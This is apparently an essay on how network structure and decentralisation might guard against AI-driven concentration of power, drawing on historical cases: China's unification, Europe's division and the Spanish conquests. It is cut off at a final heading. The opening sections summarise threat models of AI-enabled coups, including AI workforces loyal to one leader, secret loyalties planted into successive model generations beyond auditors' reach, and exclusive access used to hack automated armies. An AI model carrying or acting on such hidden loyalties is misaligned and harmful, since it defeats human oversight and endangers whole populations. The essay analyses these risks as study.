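# Network structure and decentralisation as safeguards against AI-driven concentration of power

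## What AI changes about gaining power, and how networks are described

Power concentration means that one person or a small group can make the main political, military or economic decisions without effective checks. Advanced AI could bring this about by doing the work for which every ruler so far has needed other people. Some possible safeguards are structural, because some ways of connecting territories, computer networks, software, supply chains and AI developers may make it slower or harder for one group to take control of the whole.

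The definition leaves the scale open. A general who seizes a middling country and shuts its courts has concentrated power in that country, but not in the world. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call concentration extreme only if a small group severely disempowers a majority of people and the new order sustains itself so well that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. An AI-enabled coup is a narrower concept, an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on advanced AI. Such a coup could be an intermediate or final step towards extreme concentration.

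### Why rulers have needed followers

In his eighteenth-century essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume found it surprising how easily the few govern the many. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was as true of despots as of other rulers, since an emperor can coerce his subjects only if his soldiers are willing to obey him.

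In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) mentioned forecasts that robot soldiers would soon replace human ones. In the later book version, quoted in Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she wrote that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change that, because one man could then kill at the push of a button without anyone's help.

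Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, now takes the exception seriously. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 makes almost the same argument, that a power grab needs soldiers who follow orders, officials who carry out policies and citizens who comply, and that it fails when enough of them refuse. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to regard itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with a power grab, even one by Anthropic. The constitution states the company's aim, but it is not evidence of how a model would behave under pressure from its owner.

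According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), estimates how many workers AI could replace. It starts from an estimate that the largest AI company will command about 10^23 arithmetic operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17. Dividing the first figure by the second gives between one million and ten billion human-equivalent workers. This range covers a factor of ten thousand, and the calculation assumes that AI does as much with each operation as a brain does, so the result is little more than a guide to what scale is conceivable.

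### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 about AI far more capable than any that existed then. These systems would surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion, public administration and cyber attack, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. The report's whole argument depends on this level of AI, and experts disagree about whether and when it will exist. The report describes three routes to a coup using such systems.

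One is an AI workforce with a singular loyalty, meaning that it openly obeys one leader. Human staff are loyal only conditionally, while an AI workforce would have whatever loyalties its developers trained into it. Davidson and colleagues do not expect armies to buy robots for the purpose of a coup, and they expect considerable pressure for systems that obey the law. They worry about cases where it is unclear whom the systems should obey. For example, an army under threat of war might rush to buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone specifying which comes first when the two conflict. In many countries the head of state is also the lawful commander, so an order to surround the parliament would reach the robots through a legitimate channel.

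Another is a secret loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve the institution that runs it but works for somebody else, most plausibly an executive at the company that built it. The executive first replaces human researchers with AI systems that answer to him. He then has those systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, and each generation passes it to the next. Eventually an army buys equipment designed by one of these models. By the time the army inspects the equipment, the loyalty may have been introduced years earlier, inside a private company. In 2025 this was out of reach. Researchers could train models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and the training took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Davidson and colleagues accept that detection will improve too, but doubt that auditors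 will keep up if the suspect company has much better AI than the auditors have.

The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people hold capabilities that everybody else lacks. Even where no army has handed its weapons to AI, the group could secretly design and manufacture weapons of its own, with no human workers to talk about it. Where armies have automated, the group could instead hack the machines already in service. Access can narrow because fewer organisations manage to build the best systems, and because fewer people inside those organisations get to use them. The routes also reinforce one another. Exclusive access to the best AI makes a secret loyalty harder for outsiders to find, and openly loyal AI researchers could plant one without a human witness.

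### Sudden seizure and slow accumulation

Davidson and colleagues treat backsliding, in which a head of state removes the checks on their power from inside the political system, as a separate danger from an abrupt coup. Backsliding can take years, and AI could speed it up in undramatic ways. Governments have many legal powers that they don't use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use all of them.

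Firms and countries can accumulate power too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a temporary technical lead might become permanent dominance, for instance if the leader files an enormous number of patents or shapes national and international regulation while its influence lasts. 80,000 Hours adds that if AI companies came to pay most of the taxes, governments would lose a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy, employed and content.

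AI will not necessarily concentrate power. AI research that feeds on its own results may speed up less than some expect, which would let those who are behind catch up. Voters, courts and regulators may redistribute the gains, and people who distrust their own AI may hesitate to rely on it for a coup. 80,000 Hours lists all of these possibilities and still ranks the risk among the most pressing problems.

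The difference in speed matters for any structural safeguard. A network that delays an attacker by a month may defeat a coup, if a month is long enough for others to notice and organise. The same delay would not stop a company that gains power every year through lawful contracts, so protection against slow accumulation has to come from rivals who keep pace.

### The words for networks

The thirty families of a school class can be described as a network for spreading the news that snow will close the school tomorrow. Each family is a node, or unit, and each phone number that one family holds for another is a link, or connection between two units. In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), Paul Baran, an engineer at the American research institute RAND, asked which layouts of nodes and links would still carry messages after an enemy attack. His simulations are part of the history of the internet,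 but his three types of network also apply to the school class.

- In a centralised network, one family has everybody's number and the rest have only hers. If she loses her phone, nobody hears anything.
- In a decentralised network, five families hold one another's numbers and each looks after five more. The loss of one of the five phones cuts off five households, and the loss of all five cuts off everyone.
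- In a distributed network, every family has the numbers of three or four neighbours and passes on what it hears. No family is essential, because the news can travel round a gap.

A hub is a node with far more links than most others in its network, such as the lone organiser in the centralised class. A chokepoint is a node or link that others must use and that its controller can close to them. Hubs and chokepoints are often the same nodes, but not always. The school secretary may have only one link into the class and still be a chokepoint, if the head teacher tells nobody else. A control point is anything an actor must hold to direct a system. Someone who wants to decide what the whole class hears must hold one phone in the centralised layout and five in the decentralised one. In a state, the control point may be the capital, and in software it may be the signing key, the secret code a maker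 uses to approve updates.

The diagram doesn't show whether control points have independence, meaning that taking one does not make it easier to take the next. It also doesn't show whether the systems are a monoculture, meaning that they all run the same software or model, so one flaw affects them all. A network can therefore be distributed on one level and centralised on the level beneath it. If all thirty families use the same messaging app, a fault in the app stops the whole class from communicating, even if the phone numbers form a mesh.

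### What connection does, and what isolation does

Links in a network help whoever wants to take control. An army moves faster by road than across open country, and an intruder can reach a computer faster through a data cable than by breaking into a locked room. But rivals use the same links to learn what the leader has built, copy it, hire away the people who made it, and hear of attacks elsewhere in time to prepare.

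Isolation reverses both effects. It slows the attacker down, but when the attack comes, the isolated party is unfamiliar with the attacker's methods and has no allies and no news of what happened to its neighbours. Whether a connected world is safer than a fragmented one therefore depends on whether the leader advances faster than its rivals imitate it, and counting links cannot settle that.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the cost of developing a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, rises about 2.5-fold a year, but the compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on) needed to reach any fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year. Poorer groups can therefore often match a frontier model a year or two later. However, a constant delay is harmless only while progress is steady. Davidson sees a 40% chance that better software alone would deliver three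 years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. A rival four months behind would then face a gap like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

A technology can spread through diffusion of use, where more people are able to use it, or diffusion of control, where more people are able to inspect it, change it and run it without permission. Thirty families with the app on their phones can use it, but the company that owns the app can still switch it off. Only diffusion of control produces rivals who can keep operating after the leader turns hostile.

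Wide diffusion is not safe in itself either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dispersed capabilities are hard to monitor and govern. It also argues that concentration alone is not a catastrophe, and that any argument that it leads to one must explain why the available means of correction fail. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* similarly criticises Anthropic's text for dwelling on the risks of centralisation while nearly dismissing those of decentralisation, such as weak states and failures to coordinate. Both objections are fair, but the narrower question of what makes a system hard to seize remains.

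### Five control points

Suppose an attacker must take five control points and has a 50% chance of taking each. If the points are independent, the chance of taking all five is 0.5^5, or 1 in 32 (about 3%).

Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the points share a flaw which opens all five at once. To keep the comparison fair, each point must still fall half the time overall. If q is the chance of taking a point when there is no shared flaw, then 0.4 + 0.6q = 0.5, so q is 1/6. The attacker always takes all five points if the flaw exists, and otherwise almost never does, since (1/6)^5 is about 1 in 7,800. His overall chance of taking all five is therefore just over 40%. Somebody who tested each point separately would find the two systems equally strong.

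| Control points to take | Chance of taking all, if independent | Chance of taking all, with a 40% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 42% |
| 5 | 3% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |

Going from five points to ten makes the independent system about thirty times harder to take over, but makes no measurable difference to the system whose points share a flaw. Two independent points protect better than ten that share the flaw. Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, likewise advised engineers that reliability rises exponentially as elements are added, provided that they fail independently.

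The old need for followers can be seen as a structural safeguard, because each soldier in an army of ten thousand can refuse orders. Soldiers watch what the others do, so their choices are not fully independent, but they are far more independent than those of ten thousand robots running one model. Davidson and colleagues warn that if one company's AI systems design most of an army's machines and reuse the same software, a few vulnerabilities may be enough to compromise most of them. Civilian life has also moved some way towards relying on shared systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that systems built on humans are less prone to fail together, and cites a 2025 estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces.

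Points can also lose their independence without sharing a flaw, because an attacker may grow stronger with each success, using soldiers, money or passwords from one point to attack the next. If the attacker's chance of success starts at 50% and rises by ten percentage points with every capture, all five points fall about 15% of the time, roughly five times as often as if they were independent. Conquerors gain strength this way when they recruit from provinces they have just taken.

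## Europe and China: terrain, divided rule and unification

China was first unified after seven large kingdoms had fought one another for more than two centuries, when the western kingdom of Qin conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BCE. Qin had already taken the Sichuan Basin to its south, and each later victory gave it more land, grain and soldiers for the next campaign. The six rival kingdoms had their own armies and capitals, but they were not independent control points, because the fall of each one made the next easier to conquer.

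*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) points out that Qin's rivals made the same reforms as Qin, including conscription, large irrigation works and a system of land registration. Qin still conquered them, although historians often credit its success to the minister Shang Yang, who introduced these reforms there.

The Qin dynasty lasted only 15 years, but later dynasties repeatedly reunified China. By a count that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite, one state ruled China for 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BCE and 1911. No state since Rome has united Western Europe for a comparable time. Charlemagne ruled a large part of it, and Napoleon and Hitler each held much of the continent for a few years. If terrain explains the difference, then a layout can protect against a single ruler even if nobody designed it to.

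### Mountains, coasts and forests

The best-known explanation, the fractured-land hypothesis, comes from the geographer Jared Diamond, in Prospect's *Disunity is strength* (1997) and his book *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. Europe has five large peninsulas, two large islands off its coast, dense forests, and high ranges such as the Alps and the Pyrenees between its regions. Many of these areas developed their own languages and governments. China has a smoother coast and, in Diamond's view, less formidable mountains, and two long navigable rivers run through its fertile heartland. Europe therefore had many scattered core areas, none big enough to dominate the others for long, while China's two cores gradually merged.

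The economic historian Philip Hoffman objects that China is more mountainous than Europe. According to his figures, as cited by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, mountains cover more than 37% of modern China and little more than 10% of Europe. Even in China's old farming regions, south of the Great Wall and east of Tibet, more than 33% of the land lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman rejects geography as an explanation and turns to political and economic history instead.

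Tanner Greer once found Diamond's argument convincing but gave it up when he began to study China. His *Geography and Chinese History*, published on The Scholar's Stage, points out that Chinese states have often split along natural barriers. When the Han dynasty collapsed around 200 CE, the kingdom of Shu formed inside the ring of mountains around Sichuan, Wu formed behind the Yangtze, and Wei held the north. Cao Cao, the founder of Wei, lost his fleet to fireships at the Battle of Red Cliffs and then had no way to reach either rival.

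The European half of the argument has problems too. Turchin (2020) notes in *The Great Escape*, a review of the historian Walter Scheidel's book *Escape from Rome*, that inland seas often connect places. Food shipped from Egypt and North Africa fed ancient Rome's million inhabitants. North of the Alps, a plain runs from Bordeaux to Russia with no serious obstacle to an army, which is why both Paris and Moscow have fallen to invaders from its other end. These conquests did not last, but Turchin does not think topography was the reason.

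### A simulation of conquest

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a simulation because a map doesn't show how rough the ground must be to keep two states apart. They divided the Earth's land, apart from Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagonal cells with a radius of 28 km, about a day's walk on flat ground. China takes up 1,415 of the cells and Western Europe 1,285. The simulation starts in 1000 BCE with every cell as an independent state and runs to 1500 CE in 500 five-year turns.

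In each turn a cell may get into a border conflict. The more grain its land could produce, the higher the probability, on the assumption that rich land tempts invaders. The opponent is one of the neighbouring cells, again with higher odds for a fertile one. If the same state owns both cells, nothing changes. If two states own them, they go to war, and this formula gives the chance that state A takes B's cell:

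chance that A wins = [A's resources ÷ (A's resources + B's resources)] × [1 ÷ (1 + barrier)]

A state's resources are the total productivity of its cells, so a large poor state can overwhelm a small rich one. A cell's barrier score is the sum of its scores for ruggedness, heat and cold, and the formula uses the higher barrier score of the two cells in dispute. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues set each component at 2 for a cell at the 90th percentile, following a military historian's estimate that bad terrain and weather roughly double a defender's strength. A mountain cell that is both very rugged and very cold could therefore have a barrier score of 4.

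Suppose A has three times B's resources. On flat, temperate land the barrier is 0, so A wins 75% of the wars and B wins 25%. A barrier of 4 divides both chances by five, so A wins 15%, B wins 5%, and the remaining 80% change nothing.

A still wins three times as often as B. The mountain makes decisive wars five times rarer but doesn't make B stronger. Terrain in this model only delays a decisive result, which helps B only if something else happens in the meantime, for instance if A has to fight on another border. A state at war with several neighbours must divide its resources among them.

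The winner takes only one cell of the enemy state, but that cell's resources count in the winner's next war. Each conquest therefore makes the next one easier, as it did for Qin. Two other rules counteract this effect.

- **Sea crossings.** States can attack across up to about 330 km of water, but such conflicts are only a tenth as likely as those on land. A state can also use only a third of the resources it holds on the far side of a sea.
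- **Secession.** A border cell can break away. The probability is a small constant multiplied by the cell's barrier score and by the number of border cells its state has, so long frontiers through difficult country are the hardest to hold. A state covering all of Western Europe would have to conquer about 90 cells every 250 years, roughly two Austrias, just to replace what it lost. A state covering China would need about 22.

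Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues deliberately kept the secession constant low, so that rebellion would not be the main reason for Europe's division.

### What the simulations produced

They ran the simulation 30 times and measured unity with a Herfindahl index, which squares each state's share of a region's cells and adds the results. A region under one state scores 1, a region split equally between two states scores 0.5, and a region split equally among five scores 0.2.

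China centralised in every run. Its average index passed 0.5 after about 300 turns (roughly 500 CE) and came close to 1 by the end. Europe never unified, and its index was still as low as 0.2 after all 500 turns.

Qin's real conquest came after the equivalent of about 156 turns, far earlier than unification in the model. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues answer that much of southern China remained outside the first empires, and that Yunnan in the south-west became a Chinese province only in 1276. This is a fair defence of the slow average, since their index covers all of China. However, a model in which each war moves one cell can hardly reproduce the destruction of six kingdoms in nine years, so it is more useful for explaining where large states form than how suddenly somebody can seize one.

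They then removed parts of the geography to see which of them mattered.

| What they removed | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unifies | Stays divided |
| Heat and cold as barriers | Unifies | More unified by the end, still behind China |
| All terrain, climate and sea barriers | Unifies first | Unifies a few centuries later, under an empire from Eastern Europe |
| Differences in fertility | Unifies | Stays divided |
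| Both the barriers and the differences in fertility | Unifies at about Europe's pace | Unifies at about China's pace |

Barriers alone can produce the contrast, which remains when all land is equally fertile. China also unifies first on a perfectly smooth continent, because its fertile land lies closer together. The two regions behave alike only when both differences are removed. China still unifies first when Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues use other farmland data, change the rule for choosing an opponent, or add rivers and the steppe.

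One variation of the simulation gave Europe a head start towards unification by beginning from the political map of 250 CE, when the Roman Empire was intact and China was split into three kingdoms. Random crises could then break states apart. Whenever the simulated Rome collapsed, no successor restored it, but China consolidated again after every collapse.

### Where the barriers stand

Hoffman's figures describe how much high ground a region has, but conquest depends more on where that ground is. The Alps and the Pyrenees separate areas that could each support a state, such as Italy, Spain and France. China's highest mountains lie in the south and west and don't divide the plain around the Yellow River. A ruler who held that plain had flat ground at the centre of his territory and natural barriers, the Tibetan plateau and the ocean, on either side.

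The relative size of states matters as much as the natural barriers between them. In the simulations, one Chinese state soon becomes much larger than the rest, whereas Europe develops several middle-sized states at about the same time, and the largest is never as far ahead of the fifth-largest as in China. A weaker European ruler could therefore find allies strong enough to help. When one state is as far ahead as in China, its neighbours do better to join it than to resist it. Shu and Wu allied against Wei, but they could hold out only until Wei had recovered and could use the resources of the northern plain.

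The Habsburg emperor Charles V came closer than anyone since Rome to ruling Europe, through inheritance and generations of advantageous marriages rather than conquest. His lands were too scattered for him to use their combined strength. He fought the Ottomans in the Mediterranean, France in Italy and Protestant princes in Germany, could never concentrate on one of them, and finally divided his territories between his son and his brother. The places he needed to control had their own rulers, laws and enemies, so holding Spain did little to help him secure Saxony. Coalitions of middle-sized states led by Britain later stopped Louis XIV and Napoleon from dominating Europe.

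The states in the model don't plan, bargain or form alliances, because simulating this for tens of thousands of cells would take too much computing power. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect that adding strategic behaviour to the model would strengthen their result. The history of European coalitions makes this plausible, but it remains a conjecture.

### Rome, Xi'an and other misfits

Turchin objects more specifically that in an early version of the model, only 1 of 49 simulated unifications started near Xi'an, although more real ones started there than anywhere else. The city lies in the north-west, behind mountain passes, and some Chinese historians think unifiers came from there because it was easy to defend. *The Fractured Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020), a set of slides on that early version, includes a table of nine major unifications in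 which four of the dynasties had capitals in the north-west.

Turchin's own explanation is the steppe, the belt of grassland that runs from Manchuria to Romania. Its nomads had plenty of horses, every adult man fought, and they needed goods that farmers produced. Their raids pushed neighbouring farming states to combine into states large enough to resist, and larger farming states in turn gave the nomads a reason to unite. Western Europe was further from these raids, with Eastern Europe in between. On this account, China was unified from its northern frontier because its most dangerous enemies were there. All but one of its unifications did start in the north or north-west. Scheidel grants topography some influence but thinks the steppe may have mattered more.

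The 2023 paper partly answers the complaint. In the simplest version of its model, all Chinese unifications still begin on three plains further east and south. Adding the steppe and the easily worked soil of the north-west makes the plain around Xi'an one of the starting points, but speeds up unification only slightly. The model can therefore accommodate Turchin's explanation but does not need it to produce unification. Because the model does not include armies of horse archers, it cannot rule out that he has found the stronger cause.

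The simplest version of the model gives the wrong results outside Eurasia. It predicts large states across sub-Saharan Africa, whereas Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues count no large and lasting agrarian state there before 1500 outside Ethiopia. It also places the great American empires in Argentina and the eastern United States instead of Mexico and the Andes. The crop data overstate how productive hot regions were, and they include maize as available across the Americas from the start, although it took thousands of years to spread. The results match history much better after corrections for tropical disease, Africa's later start, the spread of maize, and the seabird droppings that fertilised Peruvian fields. The corrections are reasonable, but the modellers chose them after seeing the errors, so the improved maps are weak evidence for the theory.

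Rome also fits the simulations poorly. Neither a better climate around the Mediterranean nor a military advantage for Rome produced a Roman Empire in them. Both together produced larger Mediterranean states, which usually stopped at the Alps. Geography made a European empire unlikely, but the Roman Empire shows that it was not impossible.

### Accident and institutions

The political scientist Victoria Hui gives chance a larger role. In work from 2005 that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues discuss, she denies that China was "destined to have authoritarian rule under a unified empire" and regards Europe's division as highly contingent too. Greer makes a similar point about the year 500. China had been divided for most of the three centuries since the Han dynasty fell, and someone alive then could truthfully have said that Europe had the longer record of unified empire.

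Greer also observes that China's periods of division became shorter over time, although its terrain stayed the same. Its institutions changed, as each dynasty made it easier for the next to rule the whole country. The early Han emperors did not take their position for granted, and a revolt by seven regional kingdoms might have ended unified rule. Greer wonders whether China would exist in its present form if the revolt had succeeded.

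Wars in the simulations are random, so the winners differ between runs, but China unifies every time. This suggests that luck decided who unified China and when, but not whether anyone would. However, the runs vary only the luck of battle and leave out reforming ministers, a common script and officials who remember how the last empire worked, so they cannot show how much of China's unity came from people deliberately working for it. The safest reading is that terrain made unification easy in China and hard in Europe, and that institutions made it easier still wherever an empire had once lasted long enough to build them.

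Collapse can also be more severe in a centralised state. When random crises are added to the simulation, China swings between unity and collapse while Europe changes little. Bernal-Alvarado, Delepine and Pinedo Guadarrama (2026) traced one real collapse through records of the Han administration in *Topological Signatures of Imperial Collapse and Fragmentation*. In their data, the number of active commanderies and marquisates, the main units of local government, falls from 145 around 10 BCE to 19 in 220 CE. They also report that the three successor kingdoms were visible in the travel network thirty years before the formal partition. This second result is less impressive, because they had made travel between the future kingdoms harder in the network from 184 CE onwards.

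### What division gained, and what it cost

Because Europe had many rulers, Columbus could ask another to fund his voyage when one refused. According to Diamond's *How to Get Rich*, the king and queen of Spain turned him down on his sixth attempt and gave him three small ships on his seventh. In China, by contrast, a single emperor could abolish clocks across the whole country. Diamond draws from this an "optimal fragmentation principle", which concerns whether a group does best as one large unit, a number of small ones, or a great many.

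According to Turchin's summary, Scheidel holds that competition between states was the most important condition for Europe's escape from poverty and early death, because it encouraged new technology, representative institutions and stronger governments. China was also divided at times, and its history shows a similar pattern. Confucianism, Taoism and Legalism flourished during the centuries of division before Qin's conquest, and gunpowder weapons developed quickly in periods of division but stagnated under unified dynasties. Because the pattern also holds within China, it is harder to attribute to some peculiarity of Europe.

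Turchin explains how rivalry abroad could limit power at home. Rulers would prefer absolute power, nobles would prefer not to contribute, and commoners would prefer to avoid both taxes and military service. When a dangerous neighbour is arming, they have to compromise, because a state whose people won't cooperate loses. Surviving states also copy what worked for the winners, from cannon and fortifications to methods of finance. The ruler's willingness to compromise depends on the need for followers that Hume described, so a king who could fight without his subjects would have much less reason to make concessions to them.

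Divided rule in Europe also meant frequent war. Turchin's mechanism works partly by destroying states, as when Poland-Lithuania lost its capacity for internal cooperation and its neighbours divided it up in the eighteenth century. The Dutch and the Spanish fought, with interruptions, from 1568 to 1648. People outside Europe suffered too, as the powers that kept one another in check within Europe built empires elsewhere. Hoffman puts the share of the globe that Europeans conquered between 1492 and 1914 at 84% and, according to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, attributes this to their lead in gunpowder technology. That lead came from a long military tournament among European states and was greatest against peoples whose isolation had kept them out of it.

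Unity did not bring China lasting peace either. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite research finding that population and output fluctuated more in the Chinese empire than in Europe after Rome's fall. European states fought many wars but mostly survived them, while China had longer periods of internal peace with occasional breakdowns of the whole system.

### When distance shrinks

A conqueror who holds a territory for long enough can remove the barriers that once protected it. China's great rivers run from west to east, which makes it hard to carry grain between north and south, so its rulers dug the 1,776 km Grand Canal. Turchin stresses that unification came first, because only a unified state could have built the canal, which then made the next unification easier.

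Kuperman (2018), in *A model for the emergence of geopolitical division*, offers a way to estimate how much cheaper distance should matter. A state's military power in his model is

power = area ÷ exp(γM)

where M grows with the distance between the capital and every point on the border, and γ sets how heavily that distance counts. New land at first adds more strength than it costs to defend. Beyond a certain size the borders are too long and too far away, and further conquests weaken the state. Kuperman started with 400 equal states on a square grid. When pure chance decided the wars, one state eventually took everything. When power depended on distance, several survived.

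In one version, the number of surviving states is proportional to γ^(2/3), where γ measures how much distance counts. If distance counts for only an eighth as much, the number of states falls to a quarter, since (1/8)^(2/3) = 1/4. This is a toy model that leaves out mountains and rebellions, and Kuperman did not fit it to the history of any road or railway. It gives a reason to expect fewer states when distance matters less, but the exact ratio means little.

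Railways and telegraphs cut the time needed to move troops and messages far more than canals had. An army marching the roughly 1,900 km from Beijing to Guangzhou at the hexagon model's 28 km a day needs more than two months. A train at 40 km an hour covers the same distance in two days, and a telegram arrives within minutes. A government with both can hear of a revolt on the day it begins and have soldiers there within the week. This makes it much easier to suppress secession in remote provinces, one of the two limits on large states in the hexagon model. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, goes further and argues that distance no longer limits scale.

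The number of states in Europe fell, as Kuperman's model would suggest. Diamond counts about 1,000 independent statelets in the fourteenth century, 500 in 1500 and 25 states in the 1980s. Transport can't explain the whole pattern, because hundreds of these statelets had disappeared before the first railway opened, and the number had risen again to nearly 40 by 1997. Europe also never came close to having a single state. All the larger states built railways and telegraph lines, so each could govern its own territory more tightly and bring its army to the border faster, and none had the new technology to itself for long.

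Germany came closest to turning rapid conquest into lasting control. With railways, motor vehicles and radio, it overran most of continental Europe between 1939 and 1941, far faster than Qin had beaten its rivals. By 1945 it had lost all its territory to a coalition led by the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, whose main industrial centres it never captured.

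## The Spanish conquests in the Americas: isolation and central rule

An ocean separated the Aztec and Inca empires from every Eurasian army. No state in Europe had so wide a barrier, and before 1492 neither side of the ocean knew that the other existed. Yet each empire lost its capital within three years of the arrival of a few hundred Spaniards. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no capital, stayed independent until the 1880s. The conquests therefore test whether isolation protects a society, and whether a society ruled from one centre falls faster than one with many centres.

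### Tenochtitlan, 1519 to 1521

The Aztec kings ruled from Tenochtitlan, their capital on an island in a large shallow lake. They let most defeated cities keep their own rulers but took tribute from them in goods, labour and soldiers. Tlaxcallan, a state to the east, had never submitted to Aztec rule.

Hernán Cortés reached the Gulf coast in April 1519 with about 450 men, according to Hassig's *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (2016). He left a third of them in a fort at Veracruz and marched inland in August with about 300 Spaniards, 40 or 50 local warriors and 200 porters. In September he fought Tlaxcallan for three weeks, lost more than 45 Spaniards and nearly ran out of food. Hassig thinks Cortés would soon have lost everything if the Tlaxcaltecs had kept fighting.

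Tlaxcallan's leaders offered Cortés an alliance. They were losing a long war against the Aztecs and had just seen Spanish crossbows and guns break up their own formations. Armies in central Mexico seldom did this to each other because they all fought with similar weapons. A few hundred Spaniards could open gaps in an Aztec line for thousands of Tlaxcaltecs to attack through.

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest on 8 November 1519, seized its ruler Moteuczoma six days later, and governed through him into the following summer. He had taken the hub of the empire without a battle, but he could not keep it, because a captive ruler is useful only while people still obey him. In April 1520 a second Spanish force landed to arrest Cortés for disobeying orders. While he was at the coast defeating it, the men he had left in the city massacred thousands of unarmed Aztecs at a festival, and the population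 rose against them. Cortés returned with 1,300 Spaniards and 2,000 warriors from Tlaxcallan, but the Aztecs trapped them in their quarters. When Cortés's forces broke out on the night of 30 June, they lost more than 860 Spaniards and all their cannons. Moteuczoma, whose subjects had stopped obeying him, was dead, and his brother Cuitlahua took his place.

Cortés still had Tlaxcallan as an ally. Smallpox, which had arrived with the second Spanish force, reached the Valley of Mexico in October and killed about 40% of the people in central Mexico within a year, including Cuitlahua. Neither he nor his successor Cuauhtemoc had a chance to reassert Aztec power with a military campaign, and subject cities began to change sides. In January 1521 the king of Tetzcoco, the empire's second city, fled as Cortés approached with a rival claimant to the throne, and the Spaniards gained a base on the lake.

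Whenever the Spaniards reached a large city that spring, the Aztecs still beat them, three times in all. In May three columns attacked along the causeways to Tenochtitlan, each with about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 local allies, while 13 newly built ships cut off the city's food and water. Cuauhtemoc's capture on 13 August ended the siege.

Spaniards made up no more than 1% of the besieging army, and Hassig thinks local leaders probably commanded whenever large forces fought. Cortés also had to wait until after the harvest to return to the valley, because his allies' farmers couldn't leave their fields in large numbers before then.

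The conquest took 28 months. The attackers needed Tlaxcallan, Tetzcoco, the towns around the lake, the lake itself and finally the city. These points were far from independent, because each town that changed sides sent warriors against the next, much as the provinces Qin had conquered supplied soldiers for its later wars. The Aztecs learned quickly, flooding one city while the Spaniards were inside it and fighting with captured weapons, but two years was too short to breed horses or make guns.

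### Cajamarca and the Inca roads

The Inca Empire was larger, with perhaps ten million people, and its emperor commanded it more directly. Some 30,000 km of roads connected its provinces, relay runners carried the emperor's messages, and state storehouses along the roads fed his armies. In the 1520s the emperor Huayna Capac died, probably in an epidemic that had spread ahead of the Spaniards, and his sons Atahualpa and Huáscar went to war with each other. Atahualpa's generals captured Huáscar near the capital, Cusco, in April 1532.

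Francisco Pizarro reached the highland town of Cajamarca that November with 168 men, 62 of them on horseback. Atahualpa had about 40,000 soldiers nearby and, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, "felt he had little to fear". He came to meet Pizarro in the town square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards charged out of the surrounding buildings, killed at least 2,000 people and captured him, without losing a soldier. The army outside withdrew. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, suggests that its soldiers feared the unfamiliar weapons and did not want to risk the emperor's life.

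For the next eight months Pizarro gave orders to the empire through his prisoner. Atahualpa promised a ransom, and porters carried several tonnes of gold and silver to Cajamarca along the imperial roads. Three Spaniards travelled more than 1,000 km to Cusco and stripped gold from its main temple while Atahualpa's army occupied the city. They could do this because Atahualpa had ordered that nobody harm them. Atahualpa also had Huáscar killed, which removed the only other man the empire could have rallied around.

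The Spaniards executed Atahualpa in July 1533 and set out for Cusco along the main highland road, eating from its storehouses. Reinforcements had roughly doubled their number. Peoples the Incas had conquered in the previous century joined them, as did former supporters of Huáscar. They entered Cusco in November 1533, one year after the ambush. The Inca state was close to Baran's centralised network. Its two main control points, the emperor and the capital, were closely connected, since whoever held the emperor could travel safely towards the capital.

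Roads and central command could also help the Incas. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, escaped and assembled tens of thousands of men around Cusco. Manco's forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, according to Kokotajlo. Some of his men rode captured horses, and others had learned to trap cavalry in narrow gorges. The small Spanish garrison in Cusco held out for ten months, partly because its Andean allies grew from fewer than 1,000 to more than 4,000 when two of Manco's brothers and other nobles changed sides.

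Manco then withdrew to Vilcabamba, a region of steep, forested mountains north-west of Cusco. He and his successors kept a small state there for about 35 years, until the Spaniards invaded and captured the last ruler, Túpac Amaru, in 1572. The Incas had begun to catch up with Spanish tactics only after losing the capital and the resources of most of their empire.

### Enemies without a capital

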